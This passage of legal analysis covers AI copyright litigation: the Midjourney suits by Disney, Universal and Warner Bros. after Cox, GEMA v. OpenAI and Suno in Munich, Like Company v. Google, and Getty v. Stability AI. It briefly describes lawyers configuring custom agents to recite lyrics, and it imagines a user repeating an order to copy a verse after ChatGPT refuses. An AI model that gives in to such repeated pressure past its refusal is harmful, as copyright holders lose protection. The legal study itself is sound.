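On 11 June 2025, nine months before the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an image generator. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, and the federal court in Los Angeles combined the two. Midjourney trains its own models and runs the service, so it is both developer and deployer. Unlike the newspapers suing OpenAI, the studios alleged inducement from the start. Their case is therefore the main pending test of whether that theory can apply to an image generator.

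Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) mainly claims that Midjourney itself makes the copies. It alleges inducement only as a fallback, in case the court decides that subscribers make them.

### Prompts with a name and prompts without

The studios printed about forty prompts beside the images they produced. Thirty of the prompts contained the name of a character, title or studio, and nine contained no names. The studios wrote one of those nine and took the other eight from a January 2024 *IEEE Spectrum* article by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen.

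| Prompt | Character returned | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|---|
| "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Yoda | A named character |
| "Pixar" | Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* | Anything by a named studio |
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | The Minions | A description that fits one famous group of characters |
| "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man | A still from an existing film |
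| "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* | A type of subject |
| "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man | A type of scene |

Someone who types "Yoda" knows that the character already exists. They may still be wrong about whether the picture is allowed, because Disney licenses its characters to some AI companies. According to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, Disney announced an agreement that let OpenAI's image and video generators produce Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* characters. The same prompt could therefore produce a licensed picture on one service and an unlicensed one on another. Disney and Universal also allege that Midjourney misleads its subscribers into thinking the pictures are authorised. But this mistake is about licensing, and a user could correct it without seeing any training data.

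The prompts without names vary more than the studios suggest in how clearly they point to existing films or characters. A screencap is a still captured from a film, so anyone who asks for a "popular movie screencap" should expect to get one. "Protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" uses the *Star Wars* term for C-3PO. Marcus and Southen were testing whether the model would reproduce characters, and several of their prompts seem to describe a particular character without naming it. "Animated toys" and "superhero fight scene" are the most convincing examples of what a person with no character in mind might type.

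Even that person, though ignorant when they typed the prompt, would probably recognise Spider-Man before deciding whether to publish the picture. The bakery's owner was ignorant at both points because her fox was unknown where she lives. The studios could not easily have included a case like hers, since they sued over some of the most famous characters in the world.

The examples also can't show how often a short prompt produces a character by accident. Midjourney wanted to know which prompts the studios had tried without success. The law professor Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that in June 2026 the court refused to make the studios disclose prompts that had not generated material in the complaint. The public record therefore doesn't show how many attempts it took for "superhero fight scene" to produce Spider-Man.

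The studios' evidence about real subscribers mostly concerns people who wanted a character. They cite Reddit posts showing off pictures of Shrek, Deadpool and Darth Vader, including one whose poster gave the prompt as "yoda". They identify no subscriber who received a character by accident, which could matter because secondary liability needs a real infringer. Disney is also suing MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax* reports that the defence objects to Disney's own test pictures, arguing that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright. Disney responded with examples from "in the wild". If the Los Angeles court accepted the same objection, most of the evidence about prompts without names would be hard to use for the fallback claim.

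### The gallery and the unanswered letters

The best evidence of inducement is Midjourney's Explore page, a searchable gallery of subscribers' pictures that anyone can visit. The studios searched it for 32 names, from "Iron Man" to "Kung Fu Panda", and found pictures of the characters each time. The page also shows the prompts used to make the pictures, so visitors can copy them. The studios allege that Midjourney selects what appears on the page and uses the page to attract subscribers who want the studios' characters.

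That only loosely resembles the advertising in *Grokster*. Subscribers made the pictures, and a visitor who finds Iron Man by searching for "Iron Man" was already looking for the character. The studios would have a stronger case if Midjourney had put Iron Man on its home page or in an advertisement. They accuse it of using their characters in its marketing, but Midjourney (2025) pointed out in its answer to the complaint that the studios had given no examples.

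The studios also rely on two letters they sent Midjourney. Disney's letter named characters that the service was reproducing, including Spider-Man, Buzz Lightyear and the Simpsons, and Universal's letter named Shrek, the Minions and others. In December 2024 Midjourney told Disney that it was reviewing the letter, but according to the studios it never wrote again. It never answered Universal. In April 2025 Midjourney released a new version of its model, which the studios say still copies their characters.

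After *Cox*, these letters prove little about inducement. They may still help prove that any infringement by Midjourney itself was wilful, which would raise the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work.

Third, the studios argue that Midjourney deliberately trained its models to reproduce their characters. This comes closer to the other ground for liability that *Cox* left open, which is providing a service tailored to infringement. But Midjourney's models also produce a vast number of pictures that don't include anyone's characters.

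### Filters and subscriptions

Midjourney already blocks some prompts. Its rules ban nudity, real-world violence, hate speech and misleading images of public figures, and its terms allow it to close the accounts of repeat copyright infringers. The studios argue that it could also block their characters, as some competitors do, by refusing certain prompts or checking pictures before subscribers see them. The law firm Sterne Kessler concludes that Midjourney's moderation "backfired" because blocking some content became evidence that it could have blocked more.

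That evidence of control matters mainly for the vicarious claim, since a missing filter cannot by itself prove inducement. The studios have a stronger argument on profit than the record companies had against Cox. Midjourney's plans cost between $10 and $120 a month, and the more expensive ones include more fast processing time. The cheapest plan covers about 200 pictures, and any subscriber can buy extra time at $4 an hour. The studios must still prove that their characters attract paying customers, which is why they collected many Reddit posts.

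A filter can detect nudity from what a picture shows, but to detect protected characters it needs a list of them. The studios' letters supplied part of that list, but nobody had reported the bakery's fox. Blocking names, as DALL·E 3 did with Mario, would not have helped the shop owner, since she never typed one. Of the two measures the studios propose, only checking the generated pictures could have caught the fox, and only if its studio had registered it with whoever kept the list.

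### Midjourney's answer

Midjourney replied in August 2025 that its service is a tool for its users' expression. It said that it makes pictures only at their direction, often after long experimentation, and that its terms forbid them to infringe. It also argued that it cannot know whether a picture infringes unless the copyright owner tells it and it learns what the user plans to do with the picture. A picture of Darth Vader, for example, might be a private experiment, non-commercial fan art or a political joke. It might even be authorised, since Midjourney says that dozens of its subscribers have email addresses at the companies suing it.

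The point about purpose has some merit, because Midjourney does not know what happens to a picture after a subscriber downloads it. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes the lawyer Randall McCarthy making a similar argument, that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". A user like the bakery's owner, however, knows what she will do with the fox but nothing about where it came from.

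The claim that users direct the pictures is weaker for short prompts. Typing "Pixar" involves no long process of experimentation, and someone who types "superhero fight scene" leaves the choice of superheroes to the model. Disney and Universal also note that the pictures often contain costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt never mentioned.

Midjourney also argued that the studios should have used its takedown procedure under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by listing the web addresses of the pictures they objected to. That would remove a picture from the Explore page, but it would not stop the model from producing the same character again.

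In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney admitted that it had collected images from the internet with scrapers and similar tools, and that it had not publicly disclosed the details of its training. But it said it lacked the knowledge to confirm or deny that the studios' works were among the images. Lawyers use this wording routinely, and with billions of images it may have been accurate. If so, Midjourney could inspect the data but did not yet know more than its users about whether the studios' works were in it.

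The studios will now have access to Midjourney's training data that no subscriber has. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), Midjourney chose in November 2025 to answer the studios' questions by producing records under Rule 33(d) of the federal civil procedure rules. The rule allows this when finding the answer in the records would be about as much work for either side. In September 2026 the magistrate judge, Joel Richlin, approved the details. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The copy must include captions and any embedding vectors Midjourney has kept, which are lists of numbers that can be used to search for similar pictures. Someone at the company must also swear that nothing is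 missing.

### The motion after Cox

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim without a trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) says Midjourney was following OpenAI's successful strategy. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argued that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) calls the filing a motion for partial judgment. The direct claim will continue even if Midjourney wins.

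According to Law360, the studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread *Cox*, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Midjourney responded on 25 August. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports that the company called the allegations conclusory and said the studios were blaming it for things other people had done. Midjourney argued that nothing they alleged amounted to the "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement that the Supreme Court requires. PayAuthors reported in mid-October that Judge Kronstadt had not yet ruled.

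Midjourney is probably right about the Reddit posts, which it did not write, and about the letters. The Explore page is harder to dismiss. At this stage Judge Kronstadt has to accept the studios' allegation that Midjourney selects which pictures the page displays. If Midjourney chose to show an image of Iron Man with the prompt that produced it, a court could reasonably call that encouragement. The claim looks much weaker if the page only returned whatever matched a search.

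Midjourney's position has also shifted. In 2025 it faulted the studios for not sending proper notices. It now reads *Cox* to mean that ignoring even a proper notice would not have made it contributorily liable.

### The artists' case against Stability AI

*Andersen v. Stability AI* shows how much easier it was to plead inducement before *Cox*. Visual artists sued Midjourney, the AI company Runway, the online art community DeviantArt and Stability AI, which released the image model Stable Diffusion. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the claim that Stability had induced infringement to proceed. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion contained copies of their works, so that it copied them whenever anyone ran it. They quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte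 file that could recreate any of them. Judge Orrick found it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement.

DeviantArt was closer to the bakery's design website because it offered the model to its members but had not trained it. It asked Judge Orrick to dismiss the direct claim against it. According to JD Supra's *Andersen v. Stability AI*, DeviantArt's argument relied on academic articles about the technology, which the judge would not examine at that stage. DeviantArt therefore remained in the case, even though it had not chosen any of the training images.

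The artists' theory does not depend on what a user types or wants, so it would cover a prompt without a name. But it is far too broad, because if running the model always copies the artists' works, everyone who uses Stable Diffusion infringes, including a baker who generates a fox that resembles no one else's. The theory also relied on an inference from the model's design, which may no longer be enough after *Cox*. The ruling only allowed the artists to try to prove their allegations. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence, with a trial expected in 2027.

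### Users whom nobody encouraged

Inducement depends on what a company does to encourage people to infringe. Suppose Midjourney had advertised pictures of Darth Vader. Subscribers who responded would know whose character they were getting, and the studios would have a strong claim against Midjourney. Now suppose Midjourney had advertised nothing, and a subscriber who typed "superhero fight scene" received Spider-Man. The subscriber contributed three ordinary words, while Midjourney had chosen the training images and built the model that added the character. Only the first case involves inducement, although in the second Midjourney did more to cause the copying and the subscriber did less.

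Inducement liability requires a bad purpose, so the test arguably works as intended when it excuses a company that neither wanted the copy nor noticed it. But direct infringement does not require a bad purpose. If a court decides that users make the copies, a user who is as innocent as the developer is still liable.

*Grokster* partly closes this gap, because a company that promoted infringement may also be liable for copies made by users who never saw the promotion. If the Explore page is strong enough evidence of Midjourney's purpose, the studios could try to include the accidental Spider-Man in their claim. This would not help against a developer without such a page, like the AI company behind the fox.

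The main claim, direct infringement, fits the accidental copy better. The less a user chose, the harder it is to say that the user's volitional conduct made the copy. A court could decide that the subscriber makes the copy when the prompt is "Yoda", but that Midjourney makes it when the prompt is "superhero fight scene". That would base responsibility on how much the user chose, but it would require a court to examine prompts one by one, and Midjourney could object that its system runs the same way each time. Judge Kronstadt doesn't have to decide this to rule on the pending motion.

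A filter that blocks only character names would widen the gap. The filter would give Midjourney evidence that it discourages infringement, as Cox's warnings did for Cox. It would also stop many subscribers who ask for Darth Vader, but accidental copies would continue, so users who never asked for a character would make up a larger share of those still at risk of a lawsuit.

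## GEMA v. OpenAI and Like Company v. Google: provider or user as the author of the copy in Europe

American courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's operator or its user makes the copy that appears on the screen. The Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled on that question on 11 November 2025, holding two companies in the OpenAI group directly liable for copying nine song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had brought the case. A year later, an adviser to the European Union's highest court gave a more conditional answer in Like Company v. Google, a dispute about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to a Hungarian lake.

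European lawyers usually call the company that runs a chatbot its provider. Such a provider is a deployer, though OpenAI and Google also developed the models behind their chatbots.

### Nine song lyrics

The nine lyrics include those of the pop song "Atemlos" and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. The parties in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) did not dispute that all nine were in the training data, a fact that copyright owners often struggle to prove.

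GEMA's lawyers wrote the prompts. They asked ChatGPT for each song's lyrics by title, or for its chorus and then its first and second verses. They sent some prompts to ChatGPT running GPT-4 and others to custom agents, which were versions of ChatGPT they had set up on GPT-4o. They had turned off the agents' web search, so the lyrics had to come from the model, and had told each agent that it was an expert who could recite any song correctly and in full. In further tests, the lawyers asked for a song's guitar chords and requested the lyrics only if ChatGPT had left them out.

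The answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. For "Es schneit" ("It's snowing"), ChatGPT gave the chorus almost word for word but made up the verses. The judges still found the song recognisable. They ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

OpenAI answered that its models store no lyrics and generate new text from statistical patterns, and that an operator cannot know in advance what they will output. It argued that the user alone makes any copy, because the user's prompt determines the content and starts the automatic process. It also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs by repeatedly trying prompts and using the agents to steer the models away from their neutral behavior. At the very least, OpenAI wanted the court to adjust its liability as courts had done for search engines and online platforms.

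The judges considered two rights separately. One, governed by EU law, is the right of making a work available to the public. A company infringes it by giving people access to the work, whether or not they use that access. The judges found that OpenAI had infringed this right directly by giving anyone with an internet connection access to the lyrics memorised in its models.

LG München I applied German rules borrowed from criminal law to the right of reproduction. Under these rules, the infringer is the party with *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. The court held that OpenAI had this control because it ran the models, had selected the lyrics as training data and trained on them, and was responsible for the models' architecture and the resulting memorisation. The prompts were simple and specified none of the content. In the court's view, a user who merely sets off the copying with such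 a prompt is not the one who copies.

That is almost the opposite of the American button-pressing rule in *Cartoon Network*. German courts apply a similar rule to recorders. In 2024, the Federal Court of Justice treated the user of an online radio recorder as the maker of the recording. But the Munich judges said that OpenAI's models are not recording devices. A radio recorder captures a broadcast from somewhere else, whereas ChatGPT supplied the lyrics itself.

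OpenAI also tried to use the rules for platforms as a defence against direct liability. Those rules extend liability to companies that only give others the means to infringe, so they require something extra, such as a central role and deliberate conduct. The judges refused to apply these requirements to direct liability. They added that OpenAI met them anyway, since it played the central role, made money from the service and had known since at least 2021 that its models memorise training data. Such general knowledge of how the technology behaves would not have satisfied Judge Lee in California.

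The available defences also depended on who made the copy. German law lets individuals copy works for private, non-commercial use. OpenAI tried to rely on that exception, but the judges held that a company cannot. If they had treated the user as the maker, someone who asked ChatGPT for a lyric to sing at home might have had a good defence, and GEMA might then have had nobody to sue over that copy.

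The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose what it earned from the infringements and pay damages, which depend on that disclosure. GEMA lost only its claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

### When a user provokes the output

The judges left OpenAI one possible defence, that control could pass to a user who provokes the output, but they did not define provocation. Suppose a parent is using ChatGPT to prepare for Christmas, and the song at issue is Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" ("In the Christmas bakery").

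The parent asks for a cheerful children's song about Christmas baking, and ChatGPT returns Zuckowski's words. GEMA did not rely on prompts like this, but the court's reasoning easily covers it, because the model produced the song when the parent had given only a subject. The shop owner's request for a cartoon fox was the same kind of prompt.

The parent might ask for the words of "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", knowing that the song exists and wanting a copy of it. GEMA's lawyers used that prompt, and the Munich court held OpenAI liable for the answer. The court's test protects users whether or not they know they are requesting an existing work, because it depends on who determined the content, not on what the user believed. By that reasoning, Midjourney would probably be responsible for the picture it returned for "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX", although an American court could more easily attribute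 that picture to the subscriber.

Suppose the parent pastes in the first verse, orders ChatGPT to continue word for word, and repeats the order each time it refuses. This is probably provocation, because the judges stressed that GEMA's prompts specified no content, and this prompt specifies a good deal of it. But most of the court's reasons for holding OpenAI liable still apply, since OpenAI chose the training data and the second verse comes from its model. The only difference is that the user contributes more to the output, and the judges did not say how much a user must contribute for it to count as provocation.

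The custom agents suggest that it has to be quite large. A user who tells an agent that it can recite any lyric in full plainly wants a recitation, and OpenAI fairly argued that most people don't use ChatGPT this way. The court still counted the prompts as simple. The lawyers had told the agents what to do but hadn't given them any of the lyrics.

The ruling would help the shop owner with the picture on her screen, but less with her paper bags, because the judges decided who makes the copy when a chatbot answers, not who is liable when somebody publishes the answer. The law firm CMS warns in *GEMA vs. OpenAI* that users who publish outputs without checking them may face claims for injunctions or damages. German law requires fault as well as infringement for damages, so she could argue that she owes none, even if a court orders her to stop using the fox. CMS advises users to check every output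 carefully and, if possible, to have a person revise it thoroughly. She had no good way to check the fox, though she could redraw it.

The Munich judges recorded that researchers can tell whether a text is memorised without seeing the training data, by measuring the probability the model assigned to each successive word. OpenAI's programming interface could supply these probabilities. This might narrow the information gap a little for a computer scientist checking a suspicious paragraph, but it would not help someone who receives a finished picture from a website.

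It is also unclear which company would have control over the fox. OpenAI chose the data, trained the models and ran the chatbot, so the judges did not have to separate these roles. The design website only runs the service. It could argue in a German court that it had no more say in the training data than the shop owner did, and the reasoning in GEMA v. OpenAI points more strongly to the AI company.

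### The appeal and the Suno ruling

The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court and was still under appeal on 19 August 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). By then, the Munich Regional Court had ruled on GEMA's second case, against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs from written prompts. The court had planned to rule on 12 June but postponed the ruling to 31 July for internal administrative reasons, according to Wieduwilt (2026) in *GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*.

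GEMA won most of that case too. It concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. CMS reports that the court found infringement both in the storage of the songs in the model and in the outputs that users received. The court also found that Suno had obtained songs by stream-ripping, or saving copies of music that a website only streams. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* again emphasises that relatively simple prompts were enough to reproduce the works. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* again attributes responsibility to the provider, not the user, in its key takeaways.

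Suno must stop using the songs without permission, provide information and pay damages, although the judgment is not yet final. The ruling goes further than the one against OpenAI because the judges also accepted jurisdiction over training in the United States. Reed Smith notes that only collecting societies such as GEMA can use this route, so the studio that owns the fox could not.

The Munich position is less settled than GEMA's two wins suggest. The same chamber decided both cases, and no higher court has yet approved its view of control. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in the OpenAI case the chamber pointed to a pending Hungarian case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would clarify the questions of EU law.

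### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

That case is *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company publishes several free, ad-funded Hungarian news websites. In July 2023 one of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, reported that the singer Kozsó still dreamed of putting dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, to summarize the article in Hungarian.

Gemini's response described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and said that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that none of this was in the article.

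Like Company sued Google in Budapest under a right that the EU created in 2019, which lets press publishers control certain online uses of their publications. It does not claim copyright in its articles. Google replied that Gemini is a creative tool and not a database of articles, that Gemini's answer had used only some of the facts, and that the rest was hallucination. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the CJEU, as set out in the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025).

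The fourth question is whether a chatbot's provider commits an act of reproduction when the chatbot displays all or part of a press publication in response to a user's instruction that "matches" the publication's text or "refers to" it. OpenAI had raised this question in Munich. The wording covers two very different users. One has pasted in the article and can expect to see its text again, while the other, like the person who asked about the dolphins, has named an article and left Gemini to find it.

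Gemini found it on the live web. Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for pages relevant to a user's question and gives their text to the model along with the prompt. The case is therefore not about memorised training data, and the epistemic asymmetry is much smaller. Google can record which pages Gemini retrieved for an answer. The user can often check the source too, because when Gemini quotes a longer passage from a web page, it highlights the page, which the user can open with one click. A person who asks for a summary of a named article knows where the summary came from without seeing any training data.

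At the hearing, one judge brought up memorisation. Hong reports for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded that one cannot completely rule out a statistical system reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced these articles.

### Szpunar's answer

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in this case on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the CJEU before the judges decide. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating and will give judgment later.

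Szpunar dealt with the copying first and then, in a separate part, with whether the provider carries it out. He found that the publishers' right protects the way an article is written, not the facts it reports. A chatbot can infringe the right of reproduction by accessing an article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, or by reusing the article's form of expression so recognisably in its answer that a reader no longer needs the original. If its answers systematically reuse expression in this way, it generally also infringes the right of making available to the public.

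Szpunar proposed that a provider is responsible if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively, according to the Court's press office summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026). So his answer to the fourth question is yes, on conditions that concern the provider's conduct rather than the wording of the prompt.

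The first ground suits live retrieval. A company that offers to read the news and report it to users has built its product around other people's articles, and if the product regularly replaces those articles, the company can hardly blame a user for asking. The ground is harder to apply to memorised lyrics, because companies do not usually build their business on errors, and OpenAI has called memorisation a "rare bug", according to GEMA.

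That would leave the second ground, which resembles a duty of care. Szpunar's wording is close to a test the CJEU set in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a ruling on companies that host files their users upload. Under that test, a host can be liable if it knows in general terms that users are illegally sharing protected works through its service and does not take the measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. The Munich judges had refused to compare OpenAI with a hosting platform because OpenAI, unlike a host, determined the content.

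The difference affects how far a filter protects a provider from liability. On the Munich approach, a provider that produces the lyrics in response to a simple prompt is liable, even if it tried to prevent this. OpenAI told the court that it had taken many measures against repeating training material, but it still lost. On Szpunar's approach, a provider with a good filter might escape liability for the copies that get through, unless copying is inherent in its business. American publishers, by contrast, used Anthropic's filter as evidence against the company.

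Szpunar's approach would also be easier to apply to the design website that supplied the fox. Both of his grounds concern the company that offers the service, which can screen outputs even if it did not choose the training data. His opinion is about press articles, so a court would have to extend it to pictures. If it did, the website might have to show that it had taken credible measures against copied characters, while the Munich reasoning would more naturally make the AI company liable. But if the website had a good filter that missed an obscure fox, it might not be liable under Szpunar's second ground, and the question of who is responsible for the copy would remain.

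Control also limits another defence in EU law, which can exempt a hosting service from liability for information it stores at a user's request. In June 2026 the CJEU said that this exemption applies only if the provider neither knows of the information nor controls it, according to London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*. A chatbot's provider would find it hard to claim this about an answer its own system composed.

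Like Company may still lose. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them, and he did not accept that paraphrasing always avoids infringement. But the dolphin answer does not appear to meet his test, as Rijo reports. The website had no paywall to bypass, and readers would still have needed to read the article to know what it said. The swimming pool that the chatbot invented may have helped Google, whereas the invented verses in the Munich case did not help OpenAI because the output also included a recognisable chorus.

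### Objections to the case and the opinion

Some of the criticism came before Szpunar published his opinion. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, called one line of Szpunar's questions at the hearing "particularly problematic". The title refers to the worry that the case might stop courts from treating copying for training and copying in outputs as separate matters. On training, the opinion largely keeps them separate. Szpunar considered the two questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a publication. He added, for completeness, that the EU's exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. But he considered the two stages together for live retrieval, because both how a chatbot obtains an article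 and what it then writes can lead to infringement.

Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, thought the publisher's complaint plausible but urged the Court to be cautious because a ruling could have far-reaching effects. They also rightly called the reference "factually murky". It isn't even clear who typed the prompt. Rijo's account of the opinion attributes it to an unknown user, while Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, writes that Like Company typed it to test the system. Bonadio also stresses that the prompt asked for one specific article, not just news about the singer.

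Knowing who the user was would help in a case about whether a user's instruction makes the user responsible. If Like Company wrote the prompt, the evidence has the same weakness as the studios' own test prompts against Midjourney. Szpunar considered the vagueness of the reference and still found it admissible overall. He also set aside the training questions, for which the facts were thinnest. In the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional.

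That leaves the Munich court without much of the guidance it expected. If the CJEU follows Szpunar, it will say when a provider is responsible for what its chatbot writes about the news, but it may not give a binding answer on whether a model that has memorised a song contains a copy of it.

The most pointed criticism since the opinion is economic. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion and finds no source for 18 of them. Schrepel objects mainly to the assumption that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found to be true. A provider can still be the one who copies, but the objection affects what publishers would gain from that view. A right to refuse is worth little to a small website on Lake Balaton if it loses more readers by refusing Google than it loses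 to Gemini. If courts rely on a provider's business model, they will also have to study how chatbots make money and whether their answers replace the articles they draw on, and one answer about dolphins is very little evidence of either.

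## Getty Images v. Stability AI: watermarks, downloaded models and control of the training data

A week before the Munich court ruled on the nine lyrics, an English judge held Stability AI responsible for part of the output of its image model, Stable Diffusion, largely because of the data used to train it. The dispute was over watermarks. Getty Images licenses photographs, and each picture on its main website carries a grey translucent banner with the company's name. Customers get a clean version only when they buy a licence. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a similar banner on the pictures it generated, though no user had wanted one.

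Getty sued Stability in London in January 2023, but it gave up much of its case during the trial. As Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explained in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, so it dropped its claim over the training. It also dropped its copyright claim over outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the alleged copies, which left Getty little to gain. Dropping these two claims also ended its claim over its database. Getty still argued that the watermarks infringed its trade marks and that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs.

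### The prompts that produced watermarks

For each version of the model, Getty had to prove that at least one person in the UK had received a picture with a Getty watermark. It had to prove the same separately for iStock, a stock-image site it owns. Getty had agreed not to rely on prompts that contained either name.

Getty's lawyers and its technical expert tested four kinds of prompt: captions copied from Getty's websites, captions reworded by ChatGPT, captions they invented in Getty's house style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", such as "Vector art spaceship". The judge disregarded the results from the first three kinds because Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion users wrote prompts like that. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stability's customers, only one prompt of five or more words, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched a Getty caption.

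The judge accepted the short prompts because real users had typed both phrases. Other users had received watermarks without typing either phrase. One asked for a "photo of two girls hugging" and posted the result on Reddit, remarking that they hadn't asked for a Getty watermark. The studios suing Midjourney had not identified unknowing users like these.

| Version | Released | How UK users could get it | Watermarks that at least one ordinary UK user had probably received |
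|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Stability's own services, or a download from university researchers | Getty and iStock (1.2, 1.3 and 1.4) |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Stability's services or a download | Getty only |
| XL | 2023 | Stability's services or a download | None |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Stability's services only | None |

Stability knew about the watermarks before the first release, when an employee noticed something like a Getty watermark on roughly one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In March 2023 the team working on the XL version considered watermarks a reason to delay its launch, and it removed watermarked images from the training data. Getty later tried 2,600 times to get a watermark from XL or version 1.6 and failed every time, but separate tests using Getty's captions or variations on them produced four watermarks.

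Getty argued that a lack of complaints proved little, because users throw spoiled pictures away without telling anyone. The judge thought evidence would have turned up if the problem had continued, since Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord for it.

Nobody established how often watermarks appeared. The experts on both sides agreed that Getty's tests showed only that they could appear. Stability held more than 243 million pictures made by users of its website DreamStudio, but its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive. Getty did not insist, and so gave up a chance to find out what ordinary users receive. The newspapers suing OpenAI had to fight for that chance.

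CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes Getty's trade mark win as a narrow success limited to versions 1 and 2, and according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, most of the trade mark claim failed.

### Who used the trade mark

A company infringes a UK trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark in the course of trade. The courts require active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the use. Google does not use a trade mark when it lets advertisers choose the mark as a search keyword, and eBay does not use one when a seller lists counterfeit goods. Stability argued that it was in the same position because it had supplied a tool and users had made the pictures. Its barrister told the judge that the user was completely in control, but accepted when she questioned him that this was an overstatement.

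Getty's expert, the computer scientist Hany Farid, told the court that users control their prompts but not the training data or the filters the company applies. If a model had not been trained on images of dogs, he said, no prompt would make it produce a dog. He contrasted this with Photoshop, where the artist decides on every pixel. The judge accepted this evidence. The watermarks appeared because the training images had carried them, and Stability's own expert guessed that the company had failed to remove those images. Both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark, so the judge found it hard to see how a user could control when one appeared. She thought only Stability had any meaningful control over that.

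Justice Smith's reasoning resembles the Munich court's, but it may not extend to output that the user asked for, such as GEMA's lyrics. She relied heavily on the fact that the watermarks were unwanted and distinguished them from pornography and violent images, which a user may deliberately seek.

The bakery's fox falls between a requested lyric and an unwanted watermark, because the shop owner was happy with the picture but had not asked for somebody else's character. On Farid's account, she controlled the picture's subject but not whether it was a copy. An English court might find this argument persuasive in a copyright case, although Justice Smith was deciding only who had used a trade mark.

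A watermark also gives the user a warning that the fox does not. In October 2022 a user in the United States told Getty that one prompt was putting an iStock watermark on well over half of the pictures. The user had learned something about the training data from the watermark, and whom to ask about it, and asked Getty, "are these images legal to use in my projects?"

When Stability fixed the watermarks, it removed a sign that the model had been trained on Getty's photographs, but it did not remove all of those photographs from the training data. For the purposes of the trial, Stability did not dispute that it had trained the XL version on sample works from Getty's collection. XL users could therefore receive pictures with no visible sign that the model had been trained on Getty's work. Unlike the documentation for earlier versions, the documentation published with XL did not describe how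 Stability had trained the model.

Stability also had gaps in its knowledge of the training data. Its head of data strategy, who joined in October 2023, testified that he knew little about the datasets used for models released before then. Even when a developer is the only party able to inspect the data, it may have no staff who remember what went into it.

### Hosted and downloaded models

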